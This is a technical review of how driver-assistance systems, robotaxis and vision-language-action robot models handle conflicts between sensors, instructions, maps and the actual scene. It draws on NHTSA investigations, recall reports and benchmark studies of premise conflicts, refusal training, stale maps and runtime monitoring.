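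Nine crashes among millions of cars show that this failure happens, but not how often. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not to separate it by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate per mile in fog or glare. These records do not yet show whether FSD does worse in such conditions than a human driver, or than the same car would with radar.

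The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit of Tesla's late crash reports, partly to check whether any earlier reports were still missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal records, but redactions in those records leave the role of the cameras unclear.

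Supervision also makes the count harder to interpret. An attentive driver who brakes in time prevents a crash, so the failure isn't counted among the nine. When a crash does happen, it may be partly because the driver wasn't watching.

### Did removing radar stop false braking?

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened investigation PE22002, reports 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars over nine months, starting around the time Tesla began removing radar from those models. The complaints suggest that contradictory radar data was not a major cause of false braking, because removing the radar should otherwise have reduced it.

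NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), says that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the switch to vision only. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many said this happened in sunny weather with shadows on the road. A shadow returns no radar echo, so if the cameras mistook shadows for obstacles, a working radar could have contradicted them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) refers to 148 video clips of confirmed false slowdowns, which support the drivers' accounts.

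This is evidence against Musk's claim, but not conclusive evidence. Tesla was also changing its software, so the timing does not prove that removing radar caused the braking. Complaints also rose around a recall, news coverage and the opening of the inquiry. The closing document gives no rate of false braking for similar cars with radar.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at false braking in early 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. Better software may well have reduced false braking without bringing back radar. But owners may also have grown tired of complaining, so the fall in reports probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

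NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, a decision Reuters reported on July 2 in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had found no collisions and said the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case did not mean it had found the vehicles free of defects. Drivers had reduced the hazard by pressing the accelerator to override the braking.

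On the day that decision became public, the agency also asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had caused FSD to miss more real hazards. If they had, some of Tesla's smoother driving would have come from making the system less cautious in fog and glare. More serious false stops remain possible. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the stops involved a false detection.

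These protections require a driver. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs that have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger cannot press the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow, or take over when fog blocks its cameras' view.

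## When the instruction contradicts the scene

A passenger in a car without pedals can still tell it where to go, and may ask for something impossible or based on a false assumption. Most evidence on such premise conflicts comes from simulated robot arms, because in simulation researchers can change a few words of an instruction and keep everything else the same.

### How words and images become movement

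A vision-language-action model (VLA) converts its inputs into *tokens*, lists of numbers that a network can process. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical VLA called LLARVA. One network turns the camera image into visual tokens, and another turns the instruction into language tokens. The instruction also includes the type of robot and the recent positions of its joints. A third network combines all the tokens and produces the next action. In the paper's tests, an action consists of eight numbers, seven for the speeds of the arm's joints and one to open or close the gripper. The robot carries out the action, takes a new image and repeats the process.

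A VLA learns these actions by imitating demonstrations. In a simple version, training reduces this quantity:

loss = average of |predicted action − demonstrated action|

In ordinary training data, every instruction comes with a successful demonstration. The data contains no examples in which the right response to "pick up the red cup" is to keep still because there is no red cup. Demonstrations also end when the task is done, so they include no examples of giving up halfway. Most models trained this way output only movements, so they couldn't explain a refusal anyway.

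### Eight models, with and without a conflict

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) started with 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They created 1,413 conflicts by rewriting the instructions and leaving the scenes unchanged. Each rewritten instruction involves one or more steps and contains one or more errors.

The researchers paired every conflict with a valid case, in which the same model received the original instruction and started from the same position. They used five starting positions and two prompts, and in one prompt they told the model to check the instruction before acting. This came to 14,530 runs per model.

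The table shows how often each model completed the original task under the standard prompt. A high number in the last column is usually bad, because the instruction is no longer a proper request for that task.

| Model | Valid instruction (%) | Conflicting instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 |
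| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 |
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 |

The conflicts lowered every model's score, so the changed words had some effect. But six of the eight models still completed the original task more than half the time. OpenVLA did so least often, but it was also the worst at valid tasks, so its low score may reflect poor general performance more than sensitivity to the conflict.

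The type of conflict also mattered. These are averages over the eight models:

| Problem with the instruction | Valid twin (%) | Conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its requirements contradict each other | 90.5 | 69.9 |
| It names an object that isn't there | 89.8 | 64.3 |
| It describes an object's location wrongly | 89.7 | 51.0 |
| It asks for something physically impossible | 91.6 | 46.6 |

Not every model followed this order. π0-FAST completed the original task in 68.6% of runs when the instruction gave a wrong location, but in 20.8% when the request was impossible.

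Completing the original task is less safe in some cases than in others. If someone asks for the white bowl and the only bowl is black, a robot that picks up the black one may have done what the person wanted. The same substitution could be dangerous with medicine bottles. If someone asks a robot to put a bottle into a cup that is too small, and it puts the bottle on a rack as it did in training, it has done something nobody asked for. A contradictory instruction may also contain a prohibition, such as "put the bowl on the plate without touching the bowl", which the robot breaks by completing the task. The benchmark scores all of these cases alike, so it measures how often robots complete the original task despite a conflict, not how often they do harm.

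### Failing without giving up

A robot that doesn't complete a task may still have tried, for example by reaching for the usual cup and knocking it over. Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. A success rate would count it the same as a refusal.

To look for it, they selected pairs of runs in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one. They then compared the arm's movements in the two runs. One measure was how far the gripper moved toward the original object, as a share of its approach in the valid run. Another was how similar the two paths were, after matching up their timing:

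similarity = e^(−g/10)

Here g is the average gap between the paths in centimeters. Identical paths score 1, and paths 10 centimeters apart score about 0.37. The researchers also measured how much smaller the arm's movements became.

In the failed runs, the models made 59% to 74% of their usual approach on average, and reduced their movements by only 13% to 37%. A robot that stood still would make no approach and reduce its movements by 100%. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.85, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 2 to 4 centimeters.

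The early similarity is weak evidence by itself. Both runs start from the same position and the arm can't get far in 20 actions, so even an arm doing something else might score quite high. The approach to the original object is more convincing, because in the most persistent quarter of each model's failures, the gripper made about 90% or more of its usual approach. Other failures looked quite different, so not every failure was a case of persistence.

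The prompt to check the instruction and hold back if there was a conflict did not reliably help, and no model improved on all the measures of movement. With the prompt, π0-FAST and OpenVLA mistakenly completed the original task less often under conflict, but their success with valid instructions fell even more. The drops were 20.8 and 38.8 percentage points for π0-FAST, and 5.4 and 20.2 points for OpenVLA. This is probably because the models had learned to connect short task descriptions with movements, and had no examples of what to do with a warning about the task itself.

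### Do the models use the instruction at all?

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction and measured how often three models still completed the intended LIBERO task.

| Model | With instruction (%) | Without instruction (%) | Without instruction, tasks sharing one scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |
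| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT could do most of its tasks without an instruction. Fang and colleagues call this a *vision shortcut*. Developers often collect demonstrations of only a few tasks in each scene, so the network can learn to recognize the scene and perform its usual task. The instruction also usually provides only a few dozen tokens, while the images provide hundreds or thousands. The result is modality dominance, as in the detectors that relied on lidar, but here the network relies more on the camera than on the instruction.

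The last column covers ten tasks set in the same scene. The robot can't tell from the image which task to do, so success without an instruction drops to 10% or less, about what a robot would score by doing the same task every time.

A network can do fairly well even when trained without instructions. In *LangForce (2026)*, a model trained only on images completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also had instructions. This result reflects the test as much as the model, since a test that a robot can pass without instructions can't measure how well it follows them.

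Fang and colleagues therefore kept the familiar scenes but asked for different tasks that were possible in them. π0.5 did the new task in 13.2% of runs and the old one in 60.9%. In one group of scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised the three models' average success at the new one from 20% to 40%. The models could evidently do some of the new tasks, but often reached for the familiar object when it was there.

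The words still have an effect. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 381 tests on π0.5 in which they changed the instruction or the position of the objects. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of the tests, did another task from its training in 15%, and mixed familiar tasks in a few more, for a total of 69% that followed familiar behavior. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and showed no coherent movement in the other 4%.

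Chen and colleagues conclude that the robot uses the instruction to select a familiar behavior, then uses the camera to guide it. When they moved an object by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the usual place and took whatever was there. In all nine tests that combined a swap with a shift, the arm tracked the object in the usual place, even though the instruction named the other one.

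The researchers also examined the internal data that π0.5's action network receives. In 45 runs, a changed instruction had led the robot to do the wrong familiar task. For each run, they kept the image the same and compared the data produced by the changed instruction with the data produced by each of the ten training instructions. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot did, so the wording apparently determined which task it did.

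A robot's model can react strongly to a change in its instructions without doing what the new instructions require. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions? (2026)* found that changes in wording had larger effects inside GR00T N1.7 than inside π0.5. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, GR00T N1.7 did what the change required, or came close, only 14% of the time, about half as often as π0.5.

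The two sets of findings are consistent if a network learns to use whatever information was enough to identify the task in training. The image was enough when each scene had its own task, but when ten tasks shared a scene, the network also needed the words, though only to tell those ten apart. This would also explain much of the behavior in premise conflicts. A request for a white bowl that isn't in the scene resembles a familiar request for a black one, so the robot does the familiar task.

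### Making the words count for more

Fang and colleagues run the network with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference:

action = a₀ + ω × (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action based on images alone, a₁ is the action with the instruction, and ω is a number above 1. Suppose the images alone would move the gripper 10 centimeters to the right, and the instruction reduces this to 6. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 centimeters. With a separate vision-only network for a₀, this method raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. π0.5 did the old task instead in 36.2% of runs, down from 60.9%.

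Removing instructions at random during training cut π0.5's success on one group of new tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with the guidance formula. Removing sensors at random helps a detector because it should be able to work without them, but a robot should not learn to work without its instructions.

Chen and colleagues instead added training demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, so the network has to combine the words with the image. This raised π0.5's success rate with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with the same number of demonstrations, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts.

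Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, tested models with instructions that contradicted the scene. They asked for objects in colors that weren't there, or replaced "on" with "under" where that was impossible. Their remedy adjusts the model's attention and needs no new training. Networks often give a lot of attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the method cuts the attention on such tokens in the instruction by 40% and redistributes it among the other words. π0 needs a different version because it generates actions differently.

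The table shows how often each model still completed the original task. The first two columns of figures are averages over all 30 tasks, and the last two cover the ten tasks that share a scene.

| Model | All tasks, before (%) | All tasks, after (%) | Shared scene, before (%) | Shared scene, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.7 | 79.5 | 96.2 | 64.8 |
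| π0.5 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 90.4 |

The method had little effect on π0.5 and worked best where the models already needed the instruction to choose a task. That makes sense if the method can only strengthen a connection that training has created. Success with valid instructions hardly changed; the largest drop was 4 points.

On a real arm, π0 often put a cube in a drawer despite a contradictory instruction. With the method on, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detected the contradiction, but an arm that grasps at empty air may still be attempting the task. The other two remedies have a similar limitation, because they help a robot follow an unusual instruction that is possible but give it no way to refuse an impossible one.

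### Training a robot to refuse

Hsieh and colleagues added refusals to the training data. Their model, IVA, can answer in words before it acts. If someone asks it to close a blue safe and the scene contains only a jar, it should say that it can't see a safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If someone asks it to open "the top elephant", it should say there is no elephant and end the task.

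They tested IVA on nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes each. It detected every false premise that involved a plausible object and about 96% of the absurd ones. LLARVA, trained without false premises, detected none. IVA also completed 42.7% of valid tasks, compared with LLARVA's 38.7%, a difference well within the variation between tasks. So there is no sign that learning to refuse made it worse at ordinary work. (Two versions of the paper's abstract give different headline gains in detection, 97.56% and 58.89%, so the results for each task are a better guide.)

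These results show that a VLA can learn to refuse if its training includes refusals. They don't show how well it would handle new kinds of false premise, because the tests used the same kinds of instruction as the training. The overall scores can also be misleading. IVA never closed the jar, but it scored 50% on that task because it caught every false premise.

A robot may also detect a problem after it has started a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that a model that refuses to start a task may still fail to stop one already under way. They let an ordinary model begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over partway through. Others left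 a task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues relabeled demonstrations of the forbidden task so that the correct action at every step was to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the network on these together with ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a handover, the trained model completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. It still completed 97% and 93% of permitted tasks in two groups of tests. A version trained only to hold still completed no permitted tasks.

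This method requires developers to know in advance which task to forbid, so it does not detect false premises. Holding still must also be safe, as it is with a bottle but not with a pan over a lit burner.

### Planners that rarely decline

Some robots use a vision-language model as a planner, which writes a list of steps for other software to carry out. Since planners produce text, they could easily decline an instruction or ask a question. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 6,069 instructions written for 1,250 images of real scenes. Each instruction has a flaw, such as a missing object, a contradiction or a request that needs a sense of smell.

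The best of six planners, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, did so 16.5% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 27B 9.2%. On average, the planners declined or asked 41.3% of the time when an object was missing, but 2.6% of the time when the instruction was ambiguous, such as "the wooden block" when there were several. GPT 5.4 declined or asked less often when given more time to reason, perhaps because it used the time to find workarounds.

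Some failures to hold back would not be serious mistakes. If someone wants a block moved and any block will do, picking one is reasonable. In 287 of GPT 5.4's failures, the planner proposed searching for an object it couldn't see. Searching is sometimes a good plan, but the planner also assumed it would find the object.

Telling the planners that they could decline raised their refusal rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini. The contrast with Hou and colleagues' results probably comes from training, because planners learn to follow written rules while VLAs learn to imitate movements. But every instruction in the test was flawed, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't show how many valid instructions the prompted planners would have refused.

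This suggests that a planner could check an instruction before a VLA receives it. If the planner finds a problem, the robot can ask a person for help. The planner would still have to repeat the check during the task, since someone may take the cup away after the robot has set off.

### When a car's decision and path disagree

The same kind of conflict can arise between two systems in a car's software. A vision-language model may correctly decide to slow down while the planner, which computes the path, does not slow the car. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a design where the language model chooses a speed action, such as "decelerate", and a direction, such as "turn left". The planner receives that decision along with its own camera data.

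To measure agreement, the researchers convert each planned path back into a decision, such as "decelerate" for a path that loses speed. They then compare it with the language model's decision using an F1 score, which is 1 when the two always match. An earlier system, Senna, scored 0.637 on average. In one simulated drive, its language model correctly chose to decelerate, but the planner reacted too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

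After ordinary training, Senna-2 goes through two more stages to bring its planned paths and its language model's decisions into agreement. The first stage finds cases where the two differ and corrects both using what a human driver did. In the second, the car drives in simulated copies of risky real scenes. Training penalizes paths that come too close to a collision, then adjusts the language model's decisions to match the improved paths.

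Senna-2 had an F1 score of 0.760 for agreement and caused a collision in 7.7% of 256 test scenes, compared with 11.1% for Senna. That is about 20 scenes instead of 28, so chance may explain part of the difference. Better agreement was also only one of the causes. The first extra stage raised the F1 score from 0.701 to 0.764 and reduced at-fault collisions from 14.4% to 11.8%. The second reduced them to 7.7% without improving agreement further.

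Making the planner agree with the language model helps only if the model's decision is right. In another drive, Senna's language model chose to accelerate as a car cut in, and a planner that followed that decision more closely would not have prevented the crash. The decision may also be out of date, because Senna-2's language model can't yet run ten times a second on a car's own computer, so the planner uses stored results from the model's last run.

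A passenger or navigation system can also mislead a car with an instruction that contradicts the scene. Song and colleagues forced Senna-2 to keep one speed decision for a whole drive on an empty road, and the car sped up, held its speed or slowed down to match. This control is good when the order is sensible, but the car should disobey a passenger who says "speed up" as someone steps into the road, and a test on an empty road can't show whether it would. Words on a sign can mislead a car or robot too, because a vision-language model may mistake them for a command.

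A car has an advantage over a robot arm because it can usually reject an instruction without stopping. If the navigation system gives the instruction "turn left" and the street on the left is closed, the car can usually drive on and find another route. To test whether cars reject the right instructions, researchers would need to pair each misleading instruction with a valid one, as Hou and colleagues did for robot arms, because otherwise a car that ignored every instruction to turn left would appear safe.

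## When the map contradicts the road

If a navigation system directs a car into a closed street, its map is probably out of date. Many driverless cars also use a much more detailed map to choose their lane and exact path, and an error in that map can have worse consequences than a wrong turn.

### What the map stores and how the car finds its place on it

A *high-definition (HD) map* records lane lines, road edges and crosswalks to within centimeters, as well as how lanes connect and which rules apply in them. *SceneEdited* (2025) describes maps built in layers, including a point cloud of the street and a semantic layer, which holds the lanes and their meaning. Researchers have done far more work on updating the semantic layer than the point cloud.

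An outdated point cloud is a problem because cars can use it to locate themselves. Satellite positioning may be off by several meters, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, so the car tests many positions and headings near the satellite estimate. For each one, it calculates where the stored walls, poles and curbs should appear, and it keeps the position that best fits its current lidar scan. If a road crew has put up a long barrier since the survey, that position may be wrong.

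Once the car knows its position, it can look up on its map what lies behind a parked truck or beyond the range of its cameras. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit in *NavMapFusion* by giving a coarse street map to a network that draws lane lines, road edges and crosswalks from camera images. They scored the network by mAP, which here reflects how many lines it draws in the right place. The map made no difference in an area of 60 by 30 meters, but it raised the score from 22.4 to 26.6 at 100 by 50 meters and from 6.1 to 9.6 at 150 by 75 meters.

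Stored information can partly replace the cameras. *ReSMap* (2026) uses satellite images taken several years apart from the test drives. With all seven cameras switched off, one version scored 46.9, while a camera-only method scored 0.2. The old images were useful because most roads had kept their layout. But with no cameras, the network could not have detected the roads that had changed.

### Checking the map against the road

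The map supplies the starting odds that a lane is open, and the sensors should be able to change them. *Trust, but Verify* (2022), which introduced the first public dataset of real map changes, warns that using a stale map as a hard prior could lead to "confident but incorrect assumptions". *Change detection* is the search for places where the map no longer fits the road. In outline, it has four steps:

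1. Predict where each mapped line, curb or sign should appear from the car's estimated position.
2. Compare these predictions with what the sensors detect.
3. Work out the likely cause of any mismatch.
4. Decide whether to follow the map or the sensors at that spot.

The third step is difficult because several causes can produce the same mismatch. Suppose the camera detects a lane line 1.5 meters to the left of its predicted position. If every other line and curb is also 1.5 meters too far left, the car has probably misjudged its own position. If the others match, either someone has moved the line or the map was wrong from the start.

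When the map shows a curb that the lidar doesn't detect, the car needs to check whether something is blocking the lidar's view. If the pulses stop at a truck in front of the spot, the scan provides no evidence about the curb. If they pass through the place where the curb should be and hit the ground beyond it, the curb is probably gone.

Most mismatches will be false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose one lane line in 1,000 has changed since the survey, and the camera fails to detect 1% of unchanged lines because the paint is worn. Among 1,000 lines, the car will find about ten false mismatches and one real change. A car that deleted a line from its map at every mismatch would usually delete a correct one. A row of cones beside the missing line would make a real change far more likely, because worn paint would not account for the cones.

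The fourth step also depends on which mistake would be worse. If the map shows an open lane but the lidar detects a barrier, the car should normally stay out of the lane. If the map shows a median but the camera shows clear asphalt, the car can usually keep to its mapped lane until it gets a better view.

### Why roadworks defeat simple rules

Both choices mean driving only where the map and the sensors agree that the road is open. Roadworks can make this impossible. One scene in *Dash2Sim*, a set of reconstructed dashcam videos, shows a driver crossing a double yellow line to get through a work zone, where a car that would not cross the mapped line would be stuck.

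Always following the map is worse, because the car could drive into a closed lane. *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026) notes that HD maps are not updated often enough to show temporary roadworks. It proposes detecting roadwork objects and calculating their positions on the map, so that other cars can avoid them too.

A car that always follows its sensors goes wrong when a truck hides the cones, or when the car detects the cones but misjudges what they mean. As *WorkDrive* (2026) explains, cones, barrels and arrow boards change which parts of the road are drivable. The car may mistake the gap between two cones for open road.

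Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on countermeasures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

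For the Bay Area events, Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The report's field for the underlying cause is blank, and the report does not list the map as a cause. The Phoenix closures were planned, so advance data about them might have helped. Such data would have helped less in the Bay Area if the software ranked another hazard above the closure.

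The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures more reliably.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was driving through an alley to pick up a passenger. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that wooden poles stood on both sides, level with the road rather than on a curb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car pulled over and hit a pole at 8 mph, but nobody was hurt.

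Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that such a collision could happen when four conditions held together:

1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

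The report does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A low score would be right for a plastic bag. The software had presumably detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. It probably misjudged what the object was or how much it mattered.

Either a mapped edge or a high score from the perception software would have kept the car away from the pole and prevented the crash. The pole was permanent, and Waymo described the map repair as bringing the map up to its own specifications, which suggests a mapping error rather than a change to the road since the survey. Change detection could still have helped, because a pole standing inside the mapped road contradicts the map.

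Waymo updated the software between May 29 and June 3, and all 672 affected vehicles had the corrected map by June 6. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), the letter acknowledging the recall, mentions only the software when describing the remedy. Repairing both was sensible because a new road edge on the map protects the car only where someone has added it, while better software can also help at poles with the same mapping error that nobody has found yet.

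### Giving a network the wrong map

Researchers can measure how much a network relies on its map by giving it a wrong one. Monninger and colleagues replaced the correct map with one from another place in the dataset. They then repeated the test with a network that had received wrong maps like these in 10% of its training.

| Map supplied | Ordinary training (mAP) | Training with some wrong maps (mAP) |
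|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| From another place | 17.8 | 24.0 |

A similar network with no map scored 22.4, so after ordinary training a wrong map was worse than none. The extra training removed almost all the harm from wrong maps, but also much of the benefit from correct ones. The second network scored nearly the same with either map, which suggests it had learned to make little use of them. By a rough calculation, its average would be better than the first network's only if more than about 23% of the maps were wrong. A designer might still prefer it, because the average does not measure how dangerous the errors are.

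Wrong maps lowered the ordinary network's score more when they looked plausible. The score fell to 17.8 with maps centered on real driving positions, but only to 20.1 with maps cut from random spots, which were often away from any road near the car.

Incomplete maps can mislead a network too. When Monninger and colleagues deleted more than about 70% of the map's road lines, the ordinary network did worse than with no map. In one night scene, it also left out a side road that was missing from the map. The researchers see this as a sign of over-reliance on the map, but the network without a map missed the same road, so darkness may be the cause.

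Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, trained a network on unreliable maps. Half of the training examples contained no stored information, and when an example did include a map, many of the map's lines were out of place. The scores below cover a smaller area and come from a different test, so they are not comparable with Monninger and colleagues' scores.

| Map supplied | mAP |
|---|---|
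| Perfect | 85.6 |
| Up to ten extra elements | 85.2 |
| Up to ten elements missing | 82.5 |
| Some elements moved by up to 9 meters | 80.3 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15 degrees | 77.0 |
| Whole map shifted by up to 9 meters | 74.6 |
| None | 74.0 |

Every wrong map in this test was at least as good as having no map. Shifting the whole map hurt performance most, perhaps because its lines still fit together, so none looks out of place. But the network had been trained on individually moved lines and not on shifted maps, so the comparison is not quite fair. *D2HDMap* (2026) found that training can also help with such positioning errors, reducing the average loss from 14.2 to 10.3 points.

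The version of Peng and colleagues' network trained only with maps showed severe modality dominance, meaning it relied too heavily on one input. It scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without one, much like the detectors that failed without lidar.

These tests use artificial errors, while real changes tend to affect a few related elements, such as all the lines of one closed lane. Peng and colleagues also tried mirror-image maps, which look like real roads. In the examples they show, the network's lines followed the true road, but they report no score for this test.

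An average score can hide the failures that matter most. If 2 of 100 map elements have changed, a network that copies the old map gets 98 right and misses both changes. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) therefore score changed and unchanged elements separately in *ArgoTweak*. Their network labels each element as unchanged, inserted, deleted or altered. They trained it on realistic changes made by hand and tested it on 111 scenes with real outdated maps. Its performance dropped much less from artificial to real changes than that of networks trained on scripted changes.

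### Building the map while driving

A car can avoid some stale data by drawing its own map as it drives. Peng and colleagues' network stores the lines it detects with high confidence and reuses them in later frames. The stored lines alone raised its score from 64.9 to 74.0, an imperfect HD map alone raised it to 71.3, and the two together raised it to 80.9. The car's own map is recent, but it cannot show a road the car has not yet reached. A mistake can also persist if the network stores it and reuses it as evidence.

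Maps made this way may change from one frame to the next even when the road does not. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) argues that standard accuracy scores do not measure this instability. A planner could make the car swerve if a lane line on the map keeps jumping sideways, even if the line's average position is right.

Cars can also share what they record. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines data from many drives into one map and checks it for changes. On a first visit, a car would have only basic functions such as lane centering and emergency braking. Later cars could use the shared map for harder maneuvers, such as left turns across oncoming traffic. If a road had closed an hour ago, the map would still show it as open when the first car arrived.

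When a map is out of date, a car can often keep part of it. *M3TR* (Immel, Fehler and colleagues, 2024) points out that maps go out of date piece by piece, for example when a lane is blocked or a city adds a bike lane. Its network keeps the valid parts and redraws the rest from camera images. But the network relies on other software to find the invalid parts first, which is the difficult step in change detection.

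### Driving on an outdated map

Drawing a map correctly is useful only if the car then drives well, and some driving tests barely check whether the car reacts to the present scene. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed a planner's camera input and gave it stored data from earlier drives past the same place. The planner could no longer detect current traffic or a newly closed lane, but it still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data.

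The planner did well partly because it drove cautiously and each test lasted only four seconds. Its starting speed and acceleration also often showed that the human driver was already braking. Löwens and colleagues found much larger drops in performance in closed-loop tests on two other benchmarks. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that a planner would cope with a changed road.

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) offers a more relevant test. It turns dashcam videos from 17 US cities into closed-loop simulations of work zones. The planners received the map and the positions of surrounding objects directly, so undetected cones could not cause failures. Scores run from 0 to 100.

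| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety step | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7 |

The test penalized planners for leaving the lanes that the human driver had used. When Ghosh and colleagues counted every mapped lane as drivable instead, all the planners scored higher, so some of the lost points came from using mapped lanes that the human driver had avoided. Pluto's learned version improved the most. It receives the centerlines of mapped lanes as input, which probably helps on ordinary roads but biases it toward the wrong path when cones redirect traffic. PDM-Closed, which uses written rules, showed a similar pattern.

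The learned planners had trained on another dataset, not these scenes, so their low scores do not show how well they could do with suitable training. The reconstructed scenes were also misaligned with the map by 3 to 9 meters, at least about the width of a lane. The researchers kept only scenes in which a replay of the human's drive scored above 90, but under the more lenient scoring. Some of the penalties may therefore come from misaligned maps rather than the roadworks.

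## Noticing the conflict in time

A car whose map wrongly shows a lane as open can still stop before the cones blocking it if its software detects the conflict early enough. A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it is running for signs that its inputs or outputs are unreliable. Its alarm is useful only if it comes while the car still has room to brake.

### The time budget

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs this much road to stop:

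distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 900/16, or about 56 meters, to stop once the brakes take hold. It also travels 30 meters for each second between the obstacle becoming detectable and the brakes taking hold, so recognizing the obstacle half a second late adds 15 meters.

Suppose the obstacle becomes detectable 80 meters ahead. The car can then travel 24 meters, or 0.8 seconds, before it must brake. If recognition takes half a second longer than that, the car is 15 meters short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 15), or about 15 meters per second, half its original speed.

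Ordinary processing uses some of the 0.8 seconds. Confirming an object over three lidar scans takes 0.3 seconds, or 9 meters at this speed. Uber's one-second braking delay would have lasted longer than the full 0.8 seconds.

### Checking the sensors

The simplest monitors check each sensor separately by counting lidar points, comparing timestamps and looking for blank or frozen images. These checks take almost no time, but they only catch missing or late data, not sensor degradation. Detecting glare or dirt takes a more elaborate check, such as the reliability gate in VG-SAF or Tesla's visibility warnings, which NHTSA suspects are defective. Neither kind of check would flag a mirror or an exhaust plume, which can mislead a sensor that is working properly.
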